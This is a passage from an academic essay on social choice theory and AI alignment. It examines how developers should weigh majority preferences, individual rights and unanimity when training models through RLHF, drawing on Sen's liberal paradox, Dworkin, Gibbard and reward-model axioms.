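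However, this reply supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. A right may rule out one answer without entitling anyone to the answer she prefers. Suppose members of party X have a right not to have a widely used model label them fascists. Answer 1 ("Party X is fascist") is then unavailable, and the developer must choose between answer 2 ("Party X is not fascist") and the neutral answer. The sixty prefer the neutral answer, which also has the higher total welfare, so neither majority rule nor aggregate welfare would give the forty answer 2. To get it, the forty would need a right to have the model tell people who believe the label is accurate that it is false.

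The distinction also affects whether a developer can respect everyone's rights at once. Many people's rights against particular answers can all be respected as long as at least one acceptable answer is left. Declining to answer will often be acceptable, though not very helpful. But if two users with different opinions each have a right to hear their own opinion from the same model, the developer must violate one of those rights.

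The strength of the rights argument also depends on whether people can avoid the model. Masley regards chatbots as private products and would rather see different communities have their own than have one model represent the majority. Someone who can easily switch models has a weak claim that any one of them interferes with her life. That response is much less convincing when a school, employer or government office requires people to use the model.

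### A private question about abortion

Suppose a woman who is considering an abortion asks a model whether it would be wrong. The harm principle can't establish that the decision is hers alone, because it permits interference to prevent harm to others, and people who oppose abortion believe it harms another person. The first premise is therefore part of the dispute, and the fact that the pregnancy is hers doesn't settle whether her preference should decide what she hears.

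She has a stronger claim to ask the question and think about it for herself. Suppose the developer is willing to discuss abortion, but a law forbids it because voters consider such conversations shameful. On Dworkin's account, the law would violate her moral independence, since the only reason for stopping her is disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a liberty, which means having no duty to refrain from something, from a claim, which puts a duty on somebody else. If the developer itself trains its model not to give opinions on abortion, she is still at liberty to ask for one, but the developer has no duty to supply it, so her wish to hear it is only a preference.

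The same is true if she wants the model not to give an opinion and it says that abortion is wrong, or that it isn't wrong. She may reasonably find this intrusive, particularly if she only asked where the nearest clinic was. But under Mill's distinction, one unwelcome opinion that she can ignore counts as persuasion rather than compulsion.

If the model deceives her by hiding legal options or presenting a moral judgment as a medical finding, it damages her ability to make the decision at all. A right against being misled would rule out such an answer even if the other ninety-nine users wanted her to receive it. It would protect her equally if most people shared her views, so it isn't a special right for minorities. It would also leave the developer free to choose among honest answers, including ones she disagrees with.

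### Ethnic slurs and the label on party X

The person an answer describes may never use the model, so she can't protect herself by closing the window. Suppose a user asks for a joke built around an ethnic slur. Ninety-nine of the model's hundred users would be happy for it to write the joke, and the other belongs to the group the slur targets. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that broad support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't show that it was just. He adds that people might accuse a model of failing to represent human values because it resists a common prejudice.

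The slur upsets her, but Dworkin shows why distress doesn't work as a general test of harm. If harm includes distress, the harm principle protects almost nothing, because people are usually distressed by conduct they would like to ban. A devout majority could use the same test to stop a model from defending atheism. But if harm means only physical and financial damage, the principle rules out many laws that nearly everyone accepts, such as zoning rules.

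Equal standing is a more promising basis for the right. A slur treats people as inferior because of their ancestry, regardless of what they have done or believe. Liberal legal systems disagree about whether to ban racist speech. Dworkin notes that British law makes it a crime to advocate racial prejudice, while the American constitution forbids Congress from passing a similar law. The American position protects speakers, but a user whose model won't write a racist joke can still write one himself. A right against slurs is therefore easier to defend as a limit on what a model produces than as a reason to imprison someone.

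Such a right would have to be narrow. A historian reading old newspapers may need to know what a slur means, and so may a member of the group who has just received it in a message. An answer that explains the word doesn't use it to express contempt. It also matters whether the right belongs to the group or to each member. *Taking Rights Seriously* allows for group rights only in theories that give groups a standing of their own. If each member holds the right, one who enjoys the joke can waive his own right, much as Nozick's boxer agrees to be hit, but he can't waive anyone else's.

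Party X's members might say that "fascist" demeans them in the same way. But people choose to join a party, and the party seeks power over everyone else. "Fascist" is also an accusation that people can support or challenge by pointing to the party's programme and its leaders' speeches. If its members could veto the word, members of other parties could presumably veto "communist", "racist" or "corrupt". Users who wanted help judging the parties before an election would then get only the descriptions the parties accepted. So the members probably have only a preference about the label, though sometimes a very strong one. A utilitarian should count any jobs or friendships they lose because of it, but those losses don't give the members a veto.

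A right becomes more plausible when the label is attached to an individual. Dworkin discusses the yellow armbands that the Nazis forced Jews to wear and the registers of civil rights group members that some southern American states set up. These measures identified people in order to expose them to contempt or to the pressure that follows from it. He contrasts them with rules made for another purpose that cause embarrassment only as a by-product. Telling voters that party X is fascist may embarrass its members in this way, but an employer's screening system that looks up who belongs to the party and marks them down is much closer to a register. A right against such screening would restrict how the system treats a particular member but would still allow the model to describe her party.

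### A religious pupil and a school's AI tutor

A pupil who has to use her school's AI tutor can't walk away from it as an adult can from a chatbot. Suppose it asks her to write about whether divorce is wrong. She argues from scripture, and the tutor marks every religious premise as an error and lowers her grade. The school is penalising her for her view on a contested question. Mill's distinction between persuasion and compulsion favours her, although it didn't help the woman who received an unwelcome opinion about abortion.

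American constitutional law offers a close parallel. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag, after Jehovah's Witnesses objected on religious grounds. The court said the purpose of a bill of rights was to "withdraw certain subjects from the vicissitudes ...". The ruling let the children sit out the ceremony, but it didn't let them stop their classmates from saluting or require the school to hold a different ceremony.

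The pupil's right seems to be limited in the same way. She can object to being made to profess a view, or to losing marks for a well-argued essay because its premises are religious, but she can't demand that the tutor tell the whole class that her religion is correct about divorce. Her right also doesn't extend to questions that evidence can settle. A biology tutor may mark her wrong for denying that species evolve, though she is free to keep believing that they don't.

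If the tutor mentions that many people see nothing wrong with divorce, she has a preference not to hear it but probably not a right. The case becomes harder if the tutor returns to the subject every week for years, because a child may come to treat the tutor's views as the school's. No single answer would violate her right, so a developer that reviewed answers one at a time would miss the problem.

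### Minority languages and religions

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) move from the individual pupil to whole communities. They argue that cultural, linguistic and religious rights give minorities institutions they can run on their own terms, such as bilingual schools. A minority school can choose its library books, but if it adopts an AI curriculum, it also imports a model whose assumptions come from the majority's writing. At a religious school, for example, the model may reason from secular Western premises unless told otherwise. The community can't simply build a replacement, because training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires more text than exists in many languages.

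In a 2025 test, the best models answered 80.7 per cent of questions correctly in English but only 57 per cent in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. This is a serious disadvantage for a Yoruba-speaking classroom, but it isn't a conflict between majority and minority preferences, because English speakers have no reason to want the Yoruba answers to be worse. They may just not want to pay for better ones, so the dispute is about what a developer or government owes to a small language community.

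A claim of that kind needs a positive right, which Nozick's theory doesn't provide. Abiri and Towfigh instead draw on the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who argued that a state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities" and so disadvantages others. It has to use some language in its courts and schools, for instance. On this view, special rights for minorities make up for an advantage the majority already has. The reasoning applies most clearly when a state puts a model into public schools or offices, and is harder to apply to a company whose product a community has chosen to buy.

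How a model presents a subject is closer to the dispute about contested statements. A model might describe the majority's religious festivals as ordinary customs and a minority's as exotic beliefs, without saying anything false. Members of the minority could reasonably ask for a version without those assumptions for their own schools. As with the pupil, this wouldn't entitle them to decide how the model describes religion to everyone else. An outsider comparing several faiths may be better served by a description that no follower of those faiths would have written.

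Abiri and Towfigh doubt that changing answers would help much. They argue that training on raters' preferences alters a model's answers but not its underlying knowledge, so the law should regulate the training data and how developers build models. If they are right, a community could win every dispute about individual answers and still have a model that reasons like the majority. But they probably overstate the obstacles minorities face. They say these communities will never be able to build models that reason differently, yet they also cite a proposal to attach small community models to a shared one, and work on generating training text from particular cultural perspectives. Neither is a finished solution, but if such methods work, these communities would mainly need access and money.

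### Caputo's comparison of models with judges

Caputo gives a different reason for building rights into a model. He compares a model to a judge. The training data serves as precedent, and developers then try to guide how the model extends it to new cases. He calls the underlying models "majoritarian machines" because the most common view in the training data tends to shape their answers. If most of the text about a political party is unfavourable, the model's answers will be too, unless further training prevents it.

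Asking the public may not help the minority either. Caputo discusses an experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand people what principles a model should follow. The resulting constitution contained principles most participants supported, and the model would follow them even with users who had voted against them. He would add higher-order principles for when a model should stop deferring to the majority. He takes the idea from Dworkin's ideal judge, who gives weight to the community's opinion on most questions but much less when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

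Calling the training data "majoritarian" is slightly misleading, because the most common view in the text needn't be the most common view among people. Abiri and Towfigh describe internet text as overwhelmingly English-language and Western, while most people in the world are neither English speakers nor Westerners. Further training can widen the difference. Masley points out that more Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, while the main chatbots are much more critical of him. Even without further training, a model's default answer about party X might represent people who write a lot online and be unpopular with voters. A vote would then overturn that default, and protecting minorities from the training data would be a different task from protecting them from the public.

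Caputo's proposal also requires the model to recognise when a right is at stake. He thinks models are well suited to this because they can take context into account, though he admits it isn't clear how to train such principles into them. The cases above suggest that recognising a right would be hard even for a careful person. A model told to protect minority rights could easily give the members of party X the same protection as the pupil, because both say that a majority is imposing its opinion on them.

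Comparing the model and its developer to judges also opens them to Waldron's objection, which is harder to answer in their case. Judges publish their reasons, and a higher court can often correct them. A developer could come closer to this by publishing the specific answers it rules out and why, so that the losing side could see the decision and challenge it. It would still have to explain who would hear the challenge.

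## Whether rights and unanimous preference can both be respected

A developer who lets individual rights override majority preferences could still promise never to give one answer when every user prefers another. This promise is a form of the unanimity principle that Harsanyi assumed. Anyone who believes in majority rule has to accept it, because a preference that everyone shares is also a majority preference. So does anyone who judges answers by users' total gains, because the total rises when every user gains. But Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even this promise can conflict with individual rights.

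### Sen's theorem and the novel

Sen's theorem is about rules that start from everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and choose one or more of them. It uses three conditions:

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule makes a choice whatever the rankings are.
2. Unanimity: if everyone prefers outcome x to outcome y, the rule never chooses y when x is available.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. A person is decisive over x and y if the rule never chooses the one she likes less when the other is available.

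The theorem is that no rule meets all three conditions. The two outcomes in a protected pair should differ only in something private, such as whether a person's own walls are pink or white. The third condition is minimal because it requires protection for only two people, over one pair each. A society that protects more people or more choices also meets this condition, so the theorem still applies.

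Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two men, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would like nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would be even happier if the prude had to. Their rankings are therefore:

| | First | Second | Third |
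| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude prefers that nobody read it, so his right rules out giving it to him. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his right rules out leaving it unread. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so unanimity rules out giving it to the lewd man, which was the only option left.

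In this story, the two protected pairs share one outcome, that nobody reads the book. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009), a presentation named after Sen's paper, covers the other cases. If two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. If the pairs share no outcome, suppose one person is decisive over x and y and the other over z and w. The first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right removes y and the second's removes w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so unanimity removes x and z, and no outcome is left to choose.

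Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem is about rules that must rank all the outcomes consistently. Sen's theorem requires less of a rule, which only has to leave at least one outcome that isn't ruled out.

### Mishra's three answers

Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF by treating raters as the people with rights. In his example, two raters rank three answers: (1) "Party X is fascist", (2) "Party X is not fascist", and (3) a neutral answer. Rater A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal her politics, so she ranks them 3, 1, 2. Rater B is happy to defend the party openly and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that a liberal would let A's wish to stay neutral settle the choice between answers 1 and 3, and let B settle the choice between 2 and 3. He concludes that respecting both raters in this way is inconsistent with unanimity.

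However, the conditions are consistent in this example, because a developer could satisfy them all by choosing answer 2. A's right removes answer 1 and B's right removes answer 3. Both raters prefer answer 3 to answer 1, so unanimity also removes answer 1. Answer 2 remains because B ranks it first, and unanimity can never remove an answer that somebody ranks first.

The printed text names B as the person who should decide between answers 1 and 3, although the reason it gives concerns A. Taking the text literally wouldn't change the result, because both raters prefer answer 3 to answer 1. It would also give B both rights and A none, so the example wouldn't meet the condition of minimal liberalism.

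The conflict appears if B ranks the answers 1, 2, 3 instead. A's right still removes answer 1, and B's right still removes answer 3. But now both raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, so unanimity removes answer 2, leaving no answer. With A's ranking and these two rights, this is the only ranking by B that produces a conflict. A ranks answer 3 first, so only B's right can remove it, which requires B to prefer 2 to 3. Then only unanimity can remove answer 2, which requires B to prefer 1 to 2.

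This is a strange ranking for someone who wants to defend party X, because he most wants the model to call it fascist. A dislike of neutral answers wouldn't explain it, since he would then rank the answers 2, 1, 3. He might hope that an unfair accusation would win the party some sympathy, but it's hard to see why a campaign strategy should give him a private right over what the model tells people.

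The lewd man's first choice makes sense because the outcomes in Sen's story differ in who reads the book. Mishra's three answers don't differ in who receives them, since a shared model gives everyone the same answer. A's politics may be her own business, but the model can call party X fascist without revealing anything about her.

### Two users with separate assistants

The conflict is more convincing if each user has a separate assistant. Suppose the developer can show a partisan answer, such as "Party X is fascist", only to A, only to B, or to neither. A thinks the answer is unfair and wants nobody to see it. If one of them has to see it, she would rather it were her, because she would dismiss it and B would believe it. B would enjoy reading the answer, but he would rather make A read it.

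A therefore ranks the outcomes neither, only A, only B. B ranks them only A, only B, neither. It seems reasonable to let each user decide what appears on his or her own assistant while the other's stays the same. The conflict then follows in three steps:

- A prefers neither to only A, and these outcomes differ only in what her assistant shows. Her right removes only A.
- B prefers only B to neither, and these outcomes differ only in what his assistant shows. His right removes neither.
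- Both prefer only A to only B. Unanimity removes only B.

Each of the three outcomes loses to another, in a cycle. The developer could also show the answer to both users, which wasn't possible with a single copy of the novel. This doesn't solve the problem if A would rather not see the answer even when B does, and her right covers that choice too. Her right then rules out showing it to both in favour of showing it only to B, which unanimity has already ruled out.

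If the developer gave each user a switch, A would turn the answer off and B would turn it on. Only B would then see the answer, although both would prefer that only A see it. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up with a result that both like less than another one. Many people would still think the switches had worked well, because the shared preference comes from B wanting to annoy A and A wanting to control what B reads.

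### Universal alignment, voting rules and narrow models

The largest of Mishra's three conclusions is that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. He says that any model trained this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem doesn't support this. It shows that every rule fails for some possible set of preferences, but people may not have those preferences. If A and B cared only about their own assistants, the switches would give each of them what they wanted.

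The theorem also leaves open the option of respecting everyone's rights and giving up unanimity. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of papers on welfare economics, Suzumura (2007) reports that a rule can respect everyone's rights whatever people prefer, as long as the rights don't conflict. A developer could therefore protect A and B completely by accepting the outcome "only B".

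In one of Mishra's examples, a student using a classroom assistant doesn't want to see language she considers racist. Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that a democratically trained model can't respect every student's private wishes of this kind. But a model that avoids the language respects her wish, even if most of the class would like to see that language. The conflict Sen describes would arise only if the whole class, including her, preferred some other outcome to the one that respected everyone's private wishes.

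For the same reason, the theorem has little bearing on the original dispute between sixty users and forty. The two groups disagree about every pair of answers, so unanimity rules out no answer. A party member's right against the label could therefore remove answer 1 without breaking the unanimity principle. It would break majority rule, but the theorem isn't needed to show that a right can conflict with a majority.

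If users with opposing views each had a right to hear their own view from the same model, universal alignment would be impossible for a simpler reason. But Mishra would need to show that users have such rights, and Sen's theorem doesn't show this because it takes rights as given.

Mishra's second conclusion is that developers should disclose their voting rules in model cards, the documents that describe a model's training and limits. He points out that two companies could start with the same preferences and end up with different models because they used different rules to combine them. This is a good reason for disclosure, though it doesn't depend on Sen's theorem. He would also like all developers to agree on one rule, but admits it isn't obvious how they could.

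Naming a rule might not reveal much, since nobody holds a vote in standard training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that personalisation and several newer training methods make the rule more explicit, though not all of these are settled practice. An auditor would also need to know who the raters were, which answers they compared, and whether the developer let any person or group overrule the others.

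The third conclusion is that companies should build models for narrower groups of users. This could help people who want incompatible answers from the same model, but it doesn't avoid Sen's conflict, which requires only two people. A and B have that conflict even though each already has a separate assistant. A group with similar views may be less likely to have the preferences that create the conflict, but that depends on whether its members want to control what the others see. A close religious community might agree about most contested statements and still care a great deal about what its members read.

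The theorem does create a problem for some proposals that combine consensus with rights. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by aashishreddy, compares Mishra's paper with one by Korinek and Balwit, who want AI systems to follow widely shared preferences and to fall back on fundamental rights where society disagrees. Suppose the developer applies this rule to each pair of outcomes for A and B. They agree that only A is better than only B, so consensus settles that pair. They disagree about the other two pairs, so rights settle those, and the result is the same cycle as before. The developer would still have to decide whether consensus or rights came first.

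### Letting people waive their rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should sometimes give up a right when using it would backfire. Karni formalizes this proposal in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (1976). Suppose a person has a right to x over y. She waives it if other people could respond to x, in one or more steps, by using their own rights or a unanimous preference to reach a different outcome that she likes no better than y.

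In the assistant example, A has a right to have the answer shown to neither user rather than only to her. If she uses it, B can use his right to have the answer shown only to him rather than to neither, and A likes that outcome least. She therefore waives her right. B keeps his, because using it could only lead to a unanimous move to showing the answer only to A, his favourite outcome. The developer shows the answer only to A, which both users prefer to what the switches would have given them.

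Gibbard proved that rights of this kind are always compatible with unanimity. But A may not have much of a right if she loses it whenever B wants to annoy her. She does gain something, since B no longer sees the answer. The exchange would look like an ordinary contract if she had agreed to it, but under Gibbard's rule the exchange follows from her ranking, without her agreement. A person might refuse to bargain over what she reads even when the bargain would suit her.

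Karni raises two further objections. One is that whether a person keeps a right can depend on options the rule doesn't choose. If the developer could show the answer only to A or to neither person, A would have nothing to fear from B, so she would keep her right and neither would see the answer. If the developer could also show it only to B, the rule would choose to show it only to A, and she would read something she would otherwise have avoided.

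The other objection is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Karni uses Gibbard's example of Edwin, Angelina and a judge. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would much rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina's first choice is to marry Edwin, her second is to stay single, and her last is to marry the judge. Edwin has a right to remain single, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge. If both report their preferences honestly, they stay single.

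But if Angelina pretends she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin has to waive his right, and she gets to marry Edwin. Edwin could respond by pretending he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. He would then keep his right, and unless Angelina backed down, she would marry the judge, the worst outcome for both. Karni doubts that a result should be called just if it depends on threats and on who gives way.

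The rule is also difficult to make more generous. Kelly, another social choice theorist, thought that a person shouldn't have to waive a right merely because she might end up with something she liked equally well. Suzumura proved that with this seemingly small change, no rule can respect the remaining rights for every set of preferences, even if it ignores unanimity.

### Leaving some preferences out of the count

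Sen preferred to weaken the unanimity requirement. In 1976 he distinguished between a person's preferences and the ones she wants society to count. B would rather have A read the partisan answer than read it himself, but he might think that her assistant is none of his business and ask the developer to ignore that preference. The preference against the outcome "only B" would then no longer count as unanimous, and the developer could choose that outcome.

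Suzumura gives a precise version, which starts from what people want within their own protected spheres. Here, A's right puts "neither" above "only A", and B's right puts "only B" above "neither", so the rights together give the order "only B", "neither", "only A". A person is liberal, in this technical sense, if she asks society to count only those of her preferences that agree with such an order. B keeps his preference for "only B" over "neither", which agrees with the order, and drops his preferences for "only A" over the other two outcomes. He doesn't have to give up anything that concerns his own assistant.

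A single person who withholds her preference can prevent unanimity from overriding a right, however many others there are, because unanimity requires everyone's preference to count in the same direction. Sen's result assumes that people's rights are compatible with one another, but it doesn't require anyone else to become more tolerant.

If neither A nor B is a liberal, and both insist on having all their preferences counted, the conflict remains. A developer could still discount their preferences about each other's assistants, but it would need to justify ignoring preferences that both users wanted it to respect. It would also need to know which preferences those were. A rater's comparison records which answer she prefers, but usually not whether she wants that preference to determine what someone else sees.

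Geist points out that the prude may be worried about what the lewd man will do after reading the book, and not merely nosy about his pleasures. A may have a similar worry about B. If she expects the partisan answer to make him threaten members of party X, her preference concerns possible harm to other people, and there is a much stronger case for counting it. If she simply dislikes his agreeing with the answer, she has less reason to complain when the developer leaves her preference out.

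### Rights as permitted actions

Sen's theorem treats a right as making one person's preference between two complete outcomes decisive for society. Nozick objected that a right instead lets a person do something, such as paint her own walls, and that society can then choose only among the possibilities that remain. Suzumura traces several later accounts of rights to this remark. They describe rights as one would describe a game, by listing what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions.

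Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura defended this approach in a 1992 paper with an example about shirts. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other wants or will wear. In Geist's account of their preferences, the conformist's first choice is that both wear white, and his second is that both wear blue. If they must differ, he would rather wear blue himself. The nonconformist's first choice is to wear white while the conformist wears blue, and his second is that the colours are swapped. If they must match, he would rather both wear white.

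Suppose each man is cautious and wants to avoid his worst outcome. The conformist's worst outcome is to wear white while the other man wears blue, so he wears blue. The nonconformist's worst outcome is that both wear blue, so he wears white. Each has chosen his shirt freely, but the conformist would have preferred white, given what the other man wore. If he were decisive in Sen's sense between the actual outcome and both wearing white, society would have had to rule out the actual outcome, which his own choice helped produce. Yet it seems wrong to say that anyone violated his right to choose his shirt.

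This approach also avoids a problem that arises even without a unanimity requirement. Suppose A wants her assistant to give the same answer as B's, and B wants his to give a different answer from A's. If each is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own assistant's answer, their rights together rule out every outcome, because B's right excludes those where the answers match and A's excludes those where they differ. With switches, the two users' choices always produce an outcome. One of them will be disappointed, but each still controls their own assistant.

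The conflict with unanimity remains, however. When A turns the partisan answer off and B turns it on, both are exercising their rights as permitted actions. Only B then gets the answer, though both would prefer that only A got it. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believe the conflict persists under virtually every plausible account of rights. Nozick's view makes it easier to accept, because A and B were free to make a deal and the developer wronged neither of them by letting them choose. This won't reassure someone who thinks a good rule must never leave everyone worse off than necessary.

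For a shared model, the approach gives individual users less power than Sen's definition might suggest. They can decide whether to ask about party X, how to set their own assistants and whether to believe the reply, but no single user has the right to choose the answer that everyone receives. A rater who compares two answers isn't exercising a private right either, because she is helping the developer choose what other people will see.

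### When the answers have to be consistent

So far, people have been choosing among whole outcomes. But contested statements usually depend on other statements, and a model that accepts the reasons for a conclusion shouldn't deny the conclusion. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) ext
ends Sen's result to groups that accept or reject several connected propositions. The right to decide a proposition may belong to experts on it or to people it particularly affects.

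Their example of expert rights is about carbon dioxide and global warming, but the same structure fits party X. Suppose a developer wants its model to take a position on three statements. It lets researchers who have studied the party decide whether it wants to end competitive elections, and lets historians of fascism decide whether wanting this would make it fascist. Their judgments are as follows:

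| | X wants to end competitive elections | If X wants this, X is fascist | X is fascist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party researchers | True | False | False |
| Historians | False | True | False |

Each group's judgments are consistent. The researchers think party X wants to end elections, but that this isn't enough to make it fascist. The historians think that wanting to end elections would be enough, but that the party doesn't want to. If the developer follows the researchers on what the party wants and the historians on what makes a party fascist, it follows that party X is fascist. But everyone in both groups rejects that conclusion. The model must contradict itself, overrule one of the groups, or tell users something that every expert believes is false.

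Dietrich and List prove that this can always happen when the propositions are connected in a certain way. Two propositions are conditionally dependent if accepting or rejecting each of them is compatible with some set of further propositions, but doing both is not. In the example, a person can deny that party X is fascist and accept either of the other two statements, but she can't accept both. If every pair of propositions under discussion has a link of this kind, no procedure can do all of the following:

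- work for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments;
- give at least two people the final say on one proposition each;
- accept whatever everyone accepts;
- always produce consistent collective judgments.

Sen's theorem is a special case of this result, where the propositions are about which of two outcomes is better. The result also holds for two separate groups, even if each group decides only when all its members agree. It therefore applies to proposals that would give affected minorities authority over statements about themselves. For example, if a developer let two religious communities each settle a disputed claim about its own history, the two claims together could imply something both communities reject.

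According to Dietrich and List, the conflict disappears if one person defers to the others on the matters where they have rights, or if one person makes no judgment on those matters. The second option may leave the group without a judgment on some propositions, and it requires the rights to be compatible with one another. A developer could also restrict rights to propositions that aren't linked, even through other statements the model might make. Dietrich and List think this is rarely possible in real decisions. It seems especially difficult for a model that answers questions about almost everything, although statements about one party's programme and an unrelated religion's dietary rules may not be linked.

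If the conflict does occur, how to resolve it depends on the kind of right. When experts disagree with a unanimous conclusion about a fact, the developer should ask which view is more likely to be true. The party researchers' authority over the first statement depends on their knowing more than the historians do. When the right protects someone's private life, better knowledge doesn't settle the matter, and the developer has to weigh liberty against agreement. The statement about whether wanting to end elections makes a party fascist fits neither case neatly, because historians know a great deal about fascist parties, but part of the dispute is about how people should use the word.

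### From voting rules to reward models

All these theorems assume that a rule takes everyone's preferences or judgments as input. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that developers have much less information. Theorists usually assume that each voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list, but a language model can produce endless answers, and each rater sees only a few. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has seen, rather than just pick a winner as an election does.

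Dai and Fleisig therefore restate some voting conditions for reward models. They describe an answer as a list of numbers for its features, *a*, and a person's preferences as a list of weights on those features, *θ*. The value of the answer to that person is the weighted sum ⟨*θ*, *a*⟩. Suppose everyone in the population values answer *a* above answer *a′* by more than some margin *ε*. Unanimity then requires the reward model's scores, *f*, to differ by more than *ε* in the same direction:

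*f*(*a*) − *f*(*a′*) > *ε*

This condition covers people who never rated anything and answers that were not in the training data, so a developer can't check it from the raters' comparisons alone. Some other voting conditions don't apply to reward models at all. For example, requiring that an answer win if a majority ranks it first makes little sense, because a reward model doesn't select a single winner.

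Dai and Fleisig don't offer a similar definition of an individual right. One could require the model to score *a* above *a′* whenever the person with a right over that pair prefers *a*. But the developer would have to know who that person is and which option they prefer, and ordinary rater data contains neither fact. A user who never worked as a rater couldn't exercise the right during training.

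Misreporting may matter less here than it did for Edwin and Angelina. Dai and Fleisig expect strategic behaviour to matter less when there are so many possible answers. They cite work on a simpler kind of model, where about 10 per cent of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the output substantially. But that protection depends on each person having little influence. If a developer gave some raters the final say over particular answers, one person's false report could be enough to change the output.

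Dai and Fleisig also distinguish preferences that a developer can satisfy separately for each user from judgments that must affect everyone. A's preference about her own assistant is the first kind, and what a shared model tells everyone about party X is the second.

When rights and unanimous preference conflict, Sen's rule can leave no answer to choose, but a reward model still scores every answer. Its scores will go against either a right or the unanimous preference, and the developer may not notice which. In idealised conditions, the standard training method follows the Borda rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this rule is compatible with unanimity, so Sen's theorem implies that a model trained this way can't also guarantee two people's rights. With many raters, the method doesn't let any one person's preference decide between two answers.

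Real reward models may also violate unanimity. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles as the voters, so one voter might prefer the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. They discuss an earlier proof that if the score must be a weighted sum of a response's features, the model that best fits the comparisons can score one response above another that is more helpful and less toxic. To prevent this, they suggest changing which comparisons go into the data. A developer whose reward model makes this mistake has given up unanimity without protecting anybody's rights, unlike the developer who lets A and B control their own assistants.

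## Whose preferences should count, and for how much

The result of any rule for combining preferences, whether it counts votes or adds up people's gains, depends on which preferences go into it. A developer can therefore keep the rule and still change the result by ignoring some preferences, giving some people extra weight, or deciding that preferences shouldn't settle a question at all.

### External and hostile preferences

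Dworkin separates personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external ones, which concern what other people should have, see or do. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thinks utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

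Suppose five of the model's hundred users belong to a small religion, and the developer must choose between a plain description of it and one with an insult added. Each of the other 95 would gain 1 point of pleasure from the insult, and each of the five would lose 15 points. The gains total 95 points and the losses 75, so adding the insult would raise aggregate welfare by 20 points. The pleasure people take in the insult is the only thing that counts in its favour.

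Counting that pleasure at half its value would protect the religion's five members, by 75 points to 47.5. But if only two of the hundred users belonged to the religion, the other 98 would still outweigh them, by 49 to 30. Chang points out that a large enough majority would outweigh the minority under any discount, so the preference has to be excluded completely.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought that cases in which the Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews outweighs the Jews' suffering were too fantastic to test a moral theory, because no real Nazi's desire was that strong. Chang replies that nobody needs an unusually strong desire if there are enough Nazis and few enough Jews. Such an imbalance is plausible for AI, since a popular model can have hundreds of millions of users and a small religion may have only a few thousand members.

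Dworkin first objected that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's chances would depend on how much other people liked her as well as on what they wanted for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, since it ignores something people really want. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument. He argued that utilitarianism rests on counting everyone's preferences equally, so a utilitarian can't be neutral about a preference that denies this, such as a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences count for less.

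Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction, because someone can think a political theory is false and still count its followers' wishes. Treating it as one would also exclude preferences that come from much more attractive theories than Nazism. But he agrees that a utilitarian who counts such wishes becomes a kind of pollster, sacrificing people's own interests to opinions she thinks are wrong.

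Harsanyi originally proposed excluding only hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought our obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Under that rule, the 95 users would lose their say on the insult but keep it on everything else. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later left every external preference out of the social total, including friendly ones such as a wish for members of one's own church to do well.

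### What the filter leaves behind

The wider exclusion removes most of what people want from an answer about party X. Someone who made up her mind about the party years ago has little personal use for answer 1 ("Party X is fascist") and wants the model to give it so that other people will read it. That is an external preference, even if she sincerely fears for democracy. Most people who want answer 2 ("Party X is not fascist") also have an external preference.

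In the original example, each person has 9 points at stake between those answers. Suppose that 8 of those points concern what other people read and 1 is personal, except for four party members among the forty. They could lose their jobs over the label, so all 9 of their points are personal. After filtering, the sixty have 60 points and the forty have 72, with 36 from the four members and 36 from everyone else. Answer 2 now wins because of those four people. That may be the right result, but the developer couldn't call the filter neutral between the two sides.

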